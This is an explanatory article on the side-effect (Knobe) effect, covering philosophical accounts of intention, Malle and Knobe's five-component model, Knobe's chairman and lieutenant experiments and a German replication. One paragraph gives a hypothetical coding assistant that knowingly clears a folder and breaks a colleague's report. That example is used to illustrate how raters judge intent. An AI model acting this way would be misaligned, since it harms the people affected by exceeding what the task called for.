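# The side-effect effect: how moral judgment shapes what people call intentional

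## Goals, means and side effects

The side-effect effect is a pattern in how people judge whether someone did something intentionally. When a person pursues a goal and knowingly causes harm as a side effect, people tend to say that the person caused the harm intentionally. When the side effect is a benefit, people tend to say that the person did not cause it intentionally, even if the person knew just as much about it and cared just as little. Many writers call it the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, whose 2003 experiment about a company chairman made it well known.

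The pattern surprised philosophers because most of them had assumed that whether a person did something intentionally depends on what was going on in that person's mind. They saw whether the result was good or bad as a separate question to consider afterwards.

### One drive, four kinds of result

A driver has to catch a ferry at six in the morning. She could take the main road, but she cuts through a cobbled lane instead. She knows her old van will make a terrible noise there and wake the people who live on the lane, and it does. At the far end she clips a parked car she had not seen and breaks its wing mirror.

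Catching the ferry is her goal. Driving down the lane is a means, because she does it to get to the ferry. Breaking the mirror is an accident, because she neither aimed to do it nor saw it coming. Waking the neighbours is a side effect, because she foresees it but isn't trying to do it, and it doesn't get her to the harbour any sooner.

In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe calls an outcome a side effect if the agent chooses a behaviour that she knows will bring it about, but does not choose the behaviour for that purpose. This excludes means as well as final goals. Suppose a driver on her way to a ferry knows that the noise of her car will wake a man who lives beside the lane. Waking him is a side effect. Now suppose a locked gate blocks the lane and the man has the key, so she sounds her horn to get him out of bed. He loses the same sleep, and she still knows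 that he will, but waking him is no longer a side effect because it is a means of reaching the ferry.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) used the role of intentions in planning to explain how someone can be sure that a result will follow without aiming at it. His example is a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes that it will wear down his sneakers. If he also intends to be at the track by nine, he will work out how to get there, but he won't work out how to wear down his sneakers. If they came through unharmed, he would not have failed at anything.

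The same test separates the driver's goal from the side effect. She looks for another route to the harbour if roadworks block the lane, but she doesn't look for another way to disturb the neighbours if they are away. She can even ease off the throttle in the hope that somebody sleeps through the noise, which would make no sense if waking people were her goal. Believing that something will happen is a different state of mind from planning to make it happen, and the two lead to different behaviour.

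Foreseeing the result also doesn't determine how the driver feels about it. She may be sorry for the neighbours, indifferent to them or, if she dislikes them, rather pleased. Philosophers use the term "pro-attitude" for wanting, favouring or aiming at an outcome, as opposed to merely expecting it. The pleased driver is an awkward case because she favours the result without aiming at it.

Much moral thinking rests on these distinctions. According to the doctrine of double effect, which scholars trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber, who attacks a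 military target and foresees that civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the tactical bomber may act permissibly, even if both are certain to kill the same number of civilians. Causing a harmful side effect is permissible only if the good at stake is large enough to offset the harm and, on plausible versions of the doctrine, the agent also tries to keep the harm small.

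It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect. The encyclopedia entry calls this the problem of closeness: some harms are so closely tied to the agent's means that they can be described as part of the means or as side effects. When the driver sounds her horn at the man with the key, it may be unclear whether she intends to spoil his sleep or only to get him on his feet. She cannot do one without the other, and her own thoughts may not settle the question.

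### "Intended", "intention" and "intentionally"

"She intended to wake them" and "it was her intention to wake them" describe a state of mind, whereas the similar-looking "she woke them intentionally" describes an action. A person can have an intention before acting and fail to carry it out, as when a driver intends to catch a ferry but misses it. The adverb applies only to something the person did, so a driver who missed the ferry can't have caught it intentionally.

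The verb "intend" and the noun "intention" are close in meaning, but perhaps not interchangeable. To many people, "it was her intention to wake them" presents waking them as the purpose of the drive, while "she intended to wake them" can apply a little more easily if she just knew she would wake them and went ahead. An answer to a question about one word therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

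The larger gap is between both of these and the adverb "intentionally". Bratman argued against the natural idea, which he named the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. In his example, a player who is equally good with both hands plays two video games at once, each with a target that is hard to hit. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. Since each shot is difficult, trying for both is a sensible way to improve his chances of hitting one. He hits target 1 by skill, as he was trying to.

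It seems clear that the player hit target 1 intentionally. On the Simple View, he therefore intended to hit it. But he was trying for target 2 in the same way, so he must have intended to hit that one too. He would then have two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which is irrational, yet the way he played was not irrational. Bratman concluded that the player hit target 1 intentionally without intending outright to hit it, and that he intended something else, such as to try for each target. The example involves no harm or blame, so the difference between "intended" and "intentionally" does not depend on moral cases.

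Bratman then extended the distinction between intending something and doing it intentionally to side effects. Suppose the marathon runner notices as he runs that he is wearing down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom. Bratman thought we would say he wears them down intentionally, although noticing this doesn't change his plans. *Intention* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives another example, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern discovers that the water is poisonous and keeps pumping. According to the entry, he poisons the people inside intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires their deaths.

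Bratman's theory does not specify when a foreseen result counts as brought about intentionally. He wondered whether the agent must be aware of bringing the result about and must not be indifferent to it. The second condition is important for the side-effect effect because the agents in the stories that established the effect were written to be indifferent. Bratman expected our interest in holding people responsible to shape which actions we call intentional, and he considered it a merit of his view that this could happen without distorting our descriptions of what people intend.

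Knobe and Arudra Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, considered the more radical possibility that people use the concept of intention to predict behavior, and the concept of intentional action mainly to assign praise and blame. They suspected that philosophers had linked the two concepts so tightly largely because the English words sound alike, a similarity that may not reflect how people think.

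The conference abstract *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) reports that "intentionally" occurs 7,511 times in a large corpus of contemporary American English, or about seven times per million words. Most uses concerned violence, deception, theft and the like. "Intentionally misleading" was the most frequent pairing with an adjective, and fewer than one case in ten was positive. Speakers even attached the word to verbs such as "murder" and "sabotage", which already imply intent. The abstract takes this as a reason to doubt that ordinary speakers use "intentionally" simply to say whether an action was intentional. But the shortage of positive cases, at least, may have another explanation. People seldom need to ask whether a kindness was deliberate but often need to ask it about an injury, so even a neutral word could appear mostly in bad contexts.

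### How researchers test the question

Experimental philosophers approach such matters by asking other people what they would say, instead of relying on their own intuitions as philosophers used to. They usually give people a vignette, a short written story followed by a question. The Neuroethics Blog's *experimental neuroethics* (2013) calls the standard design, which Knobe borrowed from social psychology, the "contrastive vignette technique". The researcher writes two versions of a story that differ in one crucial detail, gives each reader one of them, and compares the two groups' answers.

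*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) sets up the problem with a person who starts a programme solely to make money, believing that it will also produce "some other effect x", about which he does not care at all. Because x is unspecified, an experimenter can make it bad or good without changing the rest of the case.

Writing such a pair is harder than it looks. Changing "the noise will annoy the neighbours" to "the noise will please the neighbours" in the ferry story would make readers wonder why anyone is pleased to hear a van at half past five, and an explanation would add a second difference between the versions. A business programme that might either harm or help the environment avoids that problem. The grammar can still change slightly, since "but it will also harm" naturally becomes "and it will also help".

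Each reader is randomly assigned one of the two versions of the story. Some readers are strict about blame, some read carelessly, and some dislike companies. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly over the two groups, so a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

The answers take one of two common forms. A yes/no question yields percentages. Suppose 80 of 100 readers say yes to the harmful version and 20 of another 100 say yes to the helpful one. The gap is 60 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance might move it, is the square root of (0.8 × 0.2)/100 + (0.2 × 0.8)/100, or just under 6 points. The gap in the population the readers came from is then probably between 49 and 71 points. With 20 readers in each group, the uncertainty would be more than twice as large.

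The alternative is a seven-point scale, often running from −3 to +3 with a neutral midpoint. It shows how strongly people lean, but its averages are easy to misread. An average of 0 may mean that everybody was unsure, or that half the readers chose −3 and half +3. Two averages can also differ reliably while both are on the same side of the midpoint, say at +0.5 and +2. Readers then find one result more intentional than the other, which is a weaker finding than if they called one intentional and the other not.

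Researchers also choose whether each person reads one version or both. If each reads only one (a between-subjects design), nobody can adjust one answer to make it consistent with the other, but the researcher never observes any single person treating the two cases differently. The group figures still set a minimum for how many people would do so. With the invented figures above, if 80% would say yes to harm and 80% would say no to help, then at least 60% would do both. With 55% and 55%, the minimum is only 10%. Writing about research on moral judgment in general, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subjects designs alone cannot give an accurate estimate of how large a framing effect is. *Experimental philosophy and individual differences* adds that one group result can conceal several kinds of people with quite different patterns of answers.

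Giving each person both versions (a within-subjects design) lets the researcher count those people directly. It also reveals the study's purpose to them, and the story they read first can affect their answer to the second. Ndubuisi and Byrne (2013), in *Intentionality and Choice*, dealt with this by giving half their participants the harmful version first and the other half the helpful version first. In another experiment, they found that responses to a story did depend on whether people read it first or second, and they analysed only each person's response to the first story.

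### Why it matters to people who judge others

If the side-effect effect is real, moral judgment may already influence whether people call a result "merely foreseen". The encyclopedia's entry on double effect gives two cases that readers can test on themselves. In the first, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track where it kills one. In the second, he diverts it to save a rare wildflower, and again it kills one worker. Anyone who calls the death a side effect in the first case but intended in the second has described the bystander's mind differently, even though the death stands in the same relation to his plan both times. Under the doctrine of double effect, we condemn some acts because the harm was intended, which is circular if we call the harm intended because we already condemn the act.

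Jurors, managers and parents face the same difficulty when they have to say what somebody meant, and so do raters, the people or models that label and score the behaviour of AI systems. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to free up disk space. The assistant notes in its log that clearing a certain folder will stop a colleague's report from running, and it clears the folder. A rater who is asked "did the assistant break the report intentionally?" could be judging what the assistant was aiming at, whether it knew the report would break, or how bad it is that the report broke. If the assistant had instead noted that clearing the folder would fix the report, and had cleared it with the same lack of interest in the colleague, the rater might well have given the opposite answer. Somebody who later read those labels as a record of the assistant's goals would mistake a difference in outcomes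 for a difference in goals.

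## Malle and Knobe's five components of intentional action

In 1997, six years before the experiment that gave the Knobe effect its name, Knobe and the social psychologist Bertram Malle studied what ordinary people require before they call an action intentional. Philosophers had based their definitions on their own intuitions, and psychologists' definitions disagreed about what to include. Malle and Knobe's paper, *The Folk Concept of Intentionality*, drew instead on students' judgments. In *Judging Mens Rea*, Malle and Nelson (2003) retell its studies as part of an argument that criminal law should use ordinary people's concept of intentional action.

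### Agreement about twenty behaviours

Malle and Knobe first tested whether people broadly agree about which behaviours are intentional, since otherwise there would be no shared concept to analyse. Participants rated short descriptions of 20 behaviours from 0 ("not at all" intentional) to 7 ("completely"). About half of them first read a definition of acting intentionally as having a reason for what one does and choosing to do it. *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’* (Quillien and German, 2021) reused almost the whole list of behaviours, in which a woman called Anne, for example, sweats, steals a pound of peaches and gets admitted to Princeton.

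Any two participants' ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, and one person's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. The group's mean ratings had a reliability of 0.99, which is higher because reliability rises with the number of raters averaged. If n raters correlate with one another at r on average, the reliability of their mean rating is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.64, ten raters give a reliability of 0.95, and about 56 give 0.99. A second group of that size would have ranked the 20 behaviours almost identically.

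The definition made no difference to how well people agreed. Malle and Nelson take this as a sign that participants were already using their own concept, and they suspect that legal definitions may do little to help jurors either. The second conclusion is less certain, because this definition, in terms of reasons and choice, was already close to what people think. A definition that conflicted with their own concept might have had more effect.

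Despite the high correlations, people disagreed about some behaviours. When asked whether each of the 20 behaviours was intentional, yes or no, they largely agreed on 13, with fewer than 10% or more than 80% saying yes. On the other seven, between 27% and 63% said yes. According to Malle and Nelson, people can share a rule and still disagree when a description leaves out facts they need to apply it. A study described in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) supports this view. Malle added explanations to two ambiguous behaviours, driving above the speed limit and interrupting one's mother. Participants considered the behaviour intentional when the explanation gave the person's reason, and unintentional when it gave a cause that bypassed the person's reasoning.

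In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the rating study twice, with 46 and then 817 participants. They preregistered both attempts, recording their plans before collecting the data. Agreement was again high, and they again found no evidence that supplying a definition changed the ratings. However, people gave higher ratings on average when they judged the behaviours from the perspective of the person acting than when they judged as observers. Correlations cannot detect such a difference, because two groups' ratings would still correlate perfectly if one group rated every behaviour exactly half a point higher than the other.

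Malle had suggested that people under pressure to look rational might call their own ambiguous behaviour intentional, because only intentional behaviour lets them show their reasons. That may explain the higher ratings, or people may find it easier to think of reasons for their own behaviour. The replications covered only the rating study, so they support the claim that people share a concept of intentional action but do not test which components it has.

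### From four components to five

To find the components, Malle and Knobe asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty gave only synonyms, such as "on purpose". Two coders sorted the other 139 definitions and found that four ideas accounted for nearly all of them.

| Component | What counted as mentioning it | Share of definitions |
|---|---|---|
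| Intention | Deciding, choosing, meaning or planning to perform the act | 51% |
| Belief | Thinking beforehand about the act or its consequences | 39% |
| Desire | Wanting an outcome, or having it as a goal | 27% |
| Awareness | Knowing what one is doing while doing it | 23% |

No student mentioned all four components, and just over half of the 139 mentioned only one. The researchers therefore assembled the four-part concept from many partial answers. Malle and Nelson reply that the question did not ask for a complete definition, and that students who gave two or more components distinguished them carefully. One student, for example, described somebody who "gave thought to the action beforehand and chose to do it".

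Even so, it is unclear from the definitions how people would treat a side effect. Suppose the ferry driver foresees that her van will wake the neighbours and drives down the lane anyway. She wakes them intentionally if acting intentionally means thinking about the act and its consequences, but not if it requires a goal, as some students' definitions did. Only about a quarter of the definitions mentioned a goal or desire, and we cannot tell from definitions alone whether people treat that component as indispensable.

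None of the students mentioned skill in their definitions, although some philosophers had argued for including it. Malle and Knobe tested whether skill matters by giving 141 students a story about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try. He tries again and misses badly. Of these readers, 77% agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16% said that he hit it intentionally the first time. In another version he hits the triple 20 twice in a row, and 55% said that the first hit was intentional. The first throw was the same in both versions, but the second hit gave evidence that he could repeat it. Perhaps the earlier students left skill out of their definitions because they were thinking of ordinary social behaviour, in which people can usually do what they mean to do.

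In a fuller test, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. It lands on tails, which means they go. Malle and Knobe varied whether David wants to see the movie, whether he has heard that tails means going, and whether he can make a coin land the way he wants. They asked the students whether David tried to make the coin land on tails and whether he made it land that way intentionally.

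When David had both the desire and the belief, 81% of readers said that he tried to get tails. Only 21% said so when he had the desire alone, and 31% when he had the belief alone. Whether readers said that he made the coin land on tails intentionally also depended on skill. When he had the desire, the belief and the skill, 76% said that he did, but when he lacked the skill, only 3% did. Readers were thus willing to say that David tried to get tails and got it, but not that he got it intentionally.

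Malle, in *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, later found a similar gap for a rifle contest. When a marksman hit the bull's-eye by skill, 90% called the hit intentional, compared with 30% when a poor shot hit it by luck. But when a rifleman was trying to kill his aunt for her money, everyone asked said he killed her intentionally, even if his shot went wild and bounced off a post before it struck her. Moral judgment might have overridden the skill requirement, but Malle suggested another explanation, that killing takes less precision than hitting a bull's-eye because a bullet can kill somebody in many ways. When he asked whether the man hit his aunt's *heart* intentionally, 49% said yes for the lucky shot and 95% for the skilled one. People still seem to consider skill in a murder case when asked about something difficult enough.

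### The model, one component at a time

Malle and Knobe arranged the five components in two steps:

- To have an intention, a person needs a desire for an outcome and a belief that some action will lead to it.
- To act intentionally, a person needs the intention to perform that action, the skill to perform it, and awareness of carrying out the intention while doing so.

Suppose David has all five components. He wants to see the movie, knows that tails means he will go, decides to make the coin land on tails, has the skill to do so, and is aware of what he is doing as he flips it. If the coin lands on tails, he has made it do so intentionally.

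If David would rather stay at home, he has no reason to aim for tails. If he wants to go but did not hear what tails stands for, he has no reason to prefer it to heads. Either way, he forms no intention to produce tails.

Suppose instead that he wants to go and knows what tails means, but decides that tricking his friends would be shabby. He tosses the coin fairly, and it lands on tails anyway. He gets what he wanted without having intended it. Intention has to be a separate component because desire and belief can be present, and can even cause the result, without any decision to act. Quillien and German recall the philosopher Donald Davidson's case of a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip, so his desire and belief cause the fall even though he never chose to let go.

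If David decides on tails but has no control over the coin, he can try for tails and get it by luck, but he can't make the coin land on tails intentionally. It is harder to construct a case in which only awareness is missing. Suppose David plans to do his trick once everyone is watching, but while he waits he flips the coin out of habit, without noticing. It lands on tails, and his friends accept it as the toss. He had the intention and the skill, but he wasn't aware that he was carrying out the intention.

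The experiment with David did not cover this last case, because every version of the story implied that he knew what he was doing. Awareness is the least well tested of the five components, since the main evidence for it is that 23% of the definitions mentioned it.

Separating intention from intentional action also matters for blame. In an experiment reported by Malle and Nelson, 72 students read about Joan Edmonds, who plans to annoy a colleague by phoning him at home at six in the morning. In one version she calls him as planned. In the other she dials her mother's number first, and a fault at the exchange connects her to the colleague. On a scale from 0 to 7, students rated her blame for the call at 5.7 when she made it intentionally and 1.5 when it was an accident. They rated her blame for the original intention similarly in both versions, at 5.3 and 4.9.

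Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, accepts that people often rely on cues and shortcuts instead of checking all five components each time they judge someone. In his view, the components still limit what can count as intentional and settle disagreements about it. A quick judgment that violates one of the model's conditions is therefore compatible with the model, but a stable pattern of such judgments is a serious problem for it.

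### Wanting something and intending to do it

Since the model treats desire and intention as separate components, people need some way to tell them apart. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* that people consider what the state of mind is about, what part it plays in the person's reasoning, and how committed the person is.

An intention is about one's own action, whereas a desire can be about anything. A person can want a lot of money or want an athlete to win, but she can only intend to do something about it. Malle and Knobe left the verb out of sentences and had students choose one. For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight", 94% chose a verb of desire, nearly always "want". When Malle and Knobe removed "you", so that the sentence was about the speaker's own return, 82% chose "intend" or "plan". English grammar may explain part of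 this result, because "I intend you to be back" is an awkward sentence.

The tests of reasoning and commitment avoid that problem by keeping the action the same. In one sentence, Beth needs money fast, "so she _____ to buy high-risk stock", and 89% chose a verb of intention. In another, she is still afraid of losing money on the same purchase, and only 30% did, because she is still weighing up whether to buy. To test commitment, students read about a woman who might move to Europe. If she had already given notice, 84% chose a verb of intention. The figure fell to 41% if the sentence said only that she would move next year, and to 15% if moving there some day had been her childhood dream.

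A side effect is an outcome, not an action, so on Malle and Knobe's analysis a person cannot strictly intend it. They argue that people use "intended consequences" to mean consequences that the agent desired and acted to bring about. They think the phrase serves partly to assign blame, the role that Knobe and Burra later suggested for the concept of intentional action.

### A foreseen outcome that nobody wanted

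The ferry driver wants to reach the harbour, believes that the lane will get her there, and decides to take it. She can drive, and she knows what she is doing. On the five-component model, she drives down the lane intentionally.

Under the model, she wakes the neighbours intentionally only if she wants to wake them or wants something that waking them will achieve. Waking the man with the key is intentional, even if she is sorry to do it. She believes that she will wake the neighbours and is aware of it as she drives, but she lacks the desire and therefore the intention. Malle and Nelson apply the same reasoning to a dentist who knows that her treatment will hurt. They expect that most people would hesitate to say she intends the pain.

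Malle and Knobe did not test such a case directly in their 1997 studies. When David did not want to see the movie, he had no reason to expect tails, so he never knowingly brought about a result he did not want. The model's implication about side effects is therefore a natural extension of their findings.

None of the five components refers to whether an outcome is good or bad. If the dentist also foresees that the appointment will spare her patient a tedious meeting, and she doesn't care about that either, the same analysis applies to the spared meeting as to the pain. Quillien and German point out that the model therefore predicts that people will call neither a harmful nor a helpful side effect intentional. When Knobe tested this prediction in 2003, it failed for the harmful side effect.

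## The chairman experiment of 2003

The experiment grew out of a disagreement among philosophers about whether anyone ever brings about a side effect intentionally. According to Knobe, Alfred Mele held in 2001 that it is always wrong to say so, while Bratman thought it is sometimes right, as with the runner who knowingly wears down his heirloom sneakers. In support, Bratman cited the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's remark that we can't escape responsibility for the foreseen bad consequences of our acts by pleading that we did not desire them. Sidgwick wrote only of *bad* consequences, but Bratman did not mention whether the result was good or bad in his own outline of the conditions for bringing about a side effect intentionally.

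Knobe thought ordinary usage might help with such a difficult question, though he did not consider it "a court of final appeal", since people might be mistaken when they call side effects intentional. He suspected that people have no general answer about side effects, because what they say depends on what they think of the particular effect. He cited a 1976 article by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who supervised Knobe's doctorate, for this idea.

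### The chairman's two programmes

In the harmful version of the story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

In the helpful version, the vice-president says that the programme will increase profits and also help the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about helping the environment and, again, that he just wants profit. The company starts the programme, which helps the environment as predicted.

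Knobe gave the stories to 78 people in a public park in Manhattan, assigning each person one version at random. Those who read the harmful version rated how much blame the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he intentionally harmed the environment. The others rated how much praise he deserved and said whether he intentionally helped it.

Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he did *not* help it intentionally. These figures fit two groups of 39 people, with 32 in the harm group and 9 in the help group saying the effect was intentional. If the version had made no difference, we would expect 20 or 21 in each group to say so. Knobe's chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from that expectation, gave a value of 27.2. Chance alone would produce a value that high in far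 fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The gap between the groups is 59 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Even a gap of about 41 points, the low end of that range, would be large for such a small change in the story. The majorities in the two groups also gave opposite answers.

Knobe (2006) notes in *The Concept of Intentional Action* that people who call the harm intentional tend to justify their answer by the chairman's state of mind, for example by saying that he knew what would happen and went ahead anyway. But the chairman in the helpful version did the same, so this can't be the whole reason people answer differently about the two stories.

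### The lieutenant on Thompson Hill

To check whether the result came from any special views people had about corporations and pollution, Knobe wrote a second pair of stories with the same structure and gave them to 42 people in a Manhattan park.

A lieutenant orders a sergeant to send his squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In the harmful version, the sergeant objects that this will put the men in the enemy's line of fire and that some of them will surely die. The lieutenant says he knows this but doesn't care at all what happens to the soldiers and only wants to take control of the hill. The squad goes up, and some of the men die. In the helpful version, the same order takes the men out of the line of fire. The lieutenant knows this too, but again says he doesn't care and only wants the hill. The men escape being killed.

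This time 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, and 70% said that he did not intentionally take them out of it. These percentages are consistent with 17 of 22 people calling the harm intentional and 6 of 20 calling the help intentional. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 21 to 74 percentage points. The experiment therefore supports the same pattern in a different setting, but it is too small to show whether the effect is weaker there than in the boardroom.

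The lieutenant's case also raises the problem of closeness. He takes the hill by sending the squad to the hilltop, and being on the hilltop is hardly separable from being in the line of fire, so some readers may have seen the danger as part of what he ordered. But in the helpful version, leaving the line of fire is just as closely tied to the order, and most readers still said that he did not intentionally move the squad out of it. Closeness may raise the number of yes answers in both versions, but it does not explain the difference between them.

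### Blame, praise and the 1997 model

Combining the two experiments, Knobe found that people assigned an average of 4.8 points of blame for the harm but 1.4 points of praise for the help. The amount of blame or praise correlated at 0.53 with whether people called the side effect intentional. He suggested that the difference between blame and praise may explain the difference in judgments of intention.

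This correlation is hard to interpret because people who read about harm gave both higher ratings and more yes answers than people who read about help. Pooling the two groups would produce a correlation even if ratings and answers were unrelated among people who read the same version. From the published figures, the version a person read correlates at about 0.55 with the yes/no answer and about 0.61 with the rating. The product of these, 0.34, is a rough estimate of the correlation that pooling alone would produce. The actual correlation was higher, so people who gave more blame or praise than others who read the same version also seem to have been somewhat more likely to answer yes.

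The correlation does not show which judgment came first. People may call the harm intentional because they blame the chairman, or blame him because they think he did it intentionally. Or they may first judge that the harm is bad, and that judgment then influences both answers. Later experiments tried to separate these possibilities.

The results did settle one matter for Knobe. In 1997, he and Malle had concluded that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about. He now called this "too hasty". The obvious repair would be to drop the requirement of trying and say that foreseeing the effect is enough, which some philosophers already believed. But neither rule predicts both answers:

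| Rule | Did he harm it intentionally? | Did he help it intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must be trying to produce the effect | No | No |
| Foreseeing the effect is enough | Yes | Yes |
| What most people answered | Yes | No |

The five-component model yields the same results as the first rule, so it fails only in the harm case. Bratman suggested that an agent brings about a side effect intentionally only if he is not indifferent to it. This also fails in the harm case, at least as a description of ordinary usage, because the chairman says he does not care at all. Mele gave up the view that side effects are never intentional after seeing an early version of Knobe's paper.

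### Does the chairman have the same attitude in both stories?

The experiment shows that changing a side effect from good to bad can change whether people call it intentional, even when the chairman's knowledge and stated attitude stay the same. It does not show that people believe his *actual* attitude is the same in both cases.

When Knobe set out the problem in the abstract, he stipulated that the chairman doesn't care about the effect, but participants in the experiment only read what the chairman said. "I don't care at all about harming the environment" is shocking because most people think he ought to care. Readers may infer that he is callous, or even willing to do damage. "I don't care at all about helping the environment" is less revealing, because the lack of a charitable motive is unremarkable in somebody discussing profits.

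The two replies also serve different purposes in the conversation. When the vice-president mentions harm, it sounds like an objection, and the chairman overrules it, accepting the harm. When the vice-president mentions help, it sounds like a further point in the programme's favour, and the chairman makes clear that it isn't his reason. Random assignment cannot remove this difference, because it is part of the stories.

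One story suggests that the agent's attitude does matter. Cova, Dupoux and Jacob (2012), in *On Doing Things Intentionally*, describe a case devised by Mele and Fiery Cushman, in which Ann plans to fill in a pond beside her house. Al warns her that this will sadden the children who look for frogs there. Ann replies that she likes the children and will regret making them sad, but that the pond breeds mosquitoes and she is responsible for it. Only 28% of participants said that she made the children sad intentionally, so people do not always call a foreseen bad effect intentional. But Ann's regret may not explain the result, because she also has a respectable reason for acting and the harm is milder than in the chairman's case.

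If readers infer different attitudes in the two cases, moral judgment could still influence their answers, since they may infer those attitudes by asking what a decent person would care about. Moral judgment would then affect what they believe about the chairman's mind, and they might be applying the same standard of intentional action to both cases.

### Lucky shots and the need for skill

In a second 2003 paper, *Intentional Action in Folk Psychology*, Knobe asked whether moral considerations also affect how much skill people require before they call a success intentional. The agents in the paper's stories are trying to bring about the result, so it is not a side effect.

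Philosophers had already discussed a similar puzzle in the 1970s, which Nadelhoffer describes in *The Butler Problem Revisited*. In one case, Brown rolls a die hoping for a six and gets one. In the other, he puts a single cartridge in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at Smith, hoping to kill him, and does. We are inclined to say that Brown killed Smith intentionally but did not roll the six intentionally, although his chance of success was one in six both times. In 1978 the philosopher E. J. Lowe attributed this to the moral difference between the cases, and he also thought that we are wrong to call the killing intentional.

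Knobe wrote the two rifle stories that Malle later reused. A man called Jake shoots either at a bull's-eye to win a contest or at his aunt to inherit her money. In one version of each story he is an expert marksman. In the other he is a poor shot whose hand slips, but the bullet hits the bull's-eye or his aunt's heart anyway. Cova and colleagues give the percentages of people who said that he did it intentionally:

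| What Jake did | By skill | By luck |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bull's-eye | 79% | 28% |
| Killed his aunt | 95% | 76% |

Taking away his skill lowered the figure by 51 points in the contest but by only 19 points in the murder. Skill still affected people's judgments when the act was immoral, but most people no longer required it.

Another experiment in the paper added a lucky shot with a good purpose. Klaus, a soldier in the German army during the Second World War, wants to stop a mission that will kill many innocent people. He decides to shoot his own regiment's communication device, knowing that he may be imprisoned, tortured or killed for it. He is a poor shot and his hand slips, but the bullet hits the device and the mission fails. According to Knobe, 92% said he hit it intentionally, compared with 91% for the lucky shot that killed the aunt and 23% for the lucky bull's-eye. The difference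 between 76% and 91% for much the same murder shows that these percentages can vary considerably from one group of readers to another.

The people who called the lucky killing intentional had probably noticed Jake's lack of skill. When Malle showed students the lucky and skilled killings side by side, 95% called the lucky one intentional and 97% the skilled one, and about 80% correctly identified skill as the main difference. When Malle offered "not sure" as an answer, 68% still said there was "no doubt" that the lucky killing was intentional, while nobody said this of the lucky bull's-eye.

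Malle's objection to the comparison, that killing someone takes less precision than hitting a bull's-eye, still has force. It could also apply to Klaus, who may not have needed to hit any particular part of the device. Using a die avoids this problem because a six is equally hard to roll whatever depends on it. Knobe reports that Nadelhoffer tested such a case. People said that a man who hoped for a six and got one had not rolled it intentionally when the roll was morally neutral, but had when a bizarre science-fiction plot made it wrong. This is better evidence that moral considerations can reduce how much skill people require before they call an act intentional, though an outlandish plot may affect readers in other ways.

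Klaus's case also shows that people don't simply call bad results intentional and good ones unintentional, since nearly everyone called his good result intentional. Knobe proposes that people's judgments of intention follow the conditions under which they give praise and blame. People praise Klaus because he risked his life to save others, even though he needed luck. They give the chairman almost no praise for helping the environment, because he was not trying to help. Skill matters more when people praise someone for winning a contest. In Malle's study, average praise for Jake's bull's-eye fell from 5.2 to 3.1 out of 6 when he hit it by luck, whereas average blame for shooting his aunt was 5.8 either way.

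## Replications across countries, ages and groups

Knobe's two side-effect experiments of 2003 involved 120 people in Manhattan parks. This was a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach, and they may differ from people elsewhere. Later researchers also mostly used convenience samples, often of students, so for many years nobody knew how common the pattern was in a whole population.

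### A random sample of German households

In 2023 the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, gave the chairman story to people selected at random from the country's private households. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports the results for 2,295 of them. Of the 1,152 who read the harmful version, 90.5% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 7.5% of the 1,143 who read the helpful version said that he helped it intentionally.

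The gap is 83 percentage points, and the population gap is probably between 81 and 85. The estimate from Knobe's 78 readers ranged from about 41 to 77 points.

Random selection guards against bias that a larger sample would not correct. Suppose that women show a larger gap than men, and that a psychologist surveys classes in which three-quarters of the students are women. Her estimate will be too high, and surveying more such classes will narrow the range around it without correcting it. A random sample has roughly the right share of women, pensioners, atheists and any other group, including those nobody thought to check. The German sample left out children and people in nursing homes, so its figures apply to adults in private households.

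The German gap is larger than Knobe's by more than chance would easily explain. The two studies took place twenty years apart in different countries. The German team also shortened the story slightly and used the word *absichtlich* for "intentionally". Schmidt-Petri and colleagues compared their figures with earlier studies of the chairman story. None had found a higher percentage calling the harm intentional, and only one had found a lower percentage calling the help intentional. However, many of the earlier samples were so small that about half of the earlier studies' margins of error overlapped with the German ones.

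Each person read only one version, but the percentages are so extreme that at least 83% of German adults would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, provided that reading one story would not change their answer to the other.

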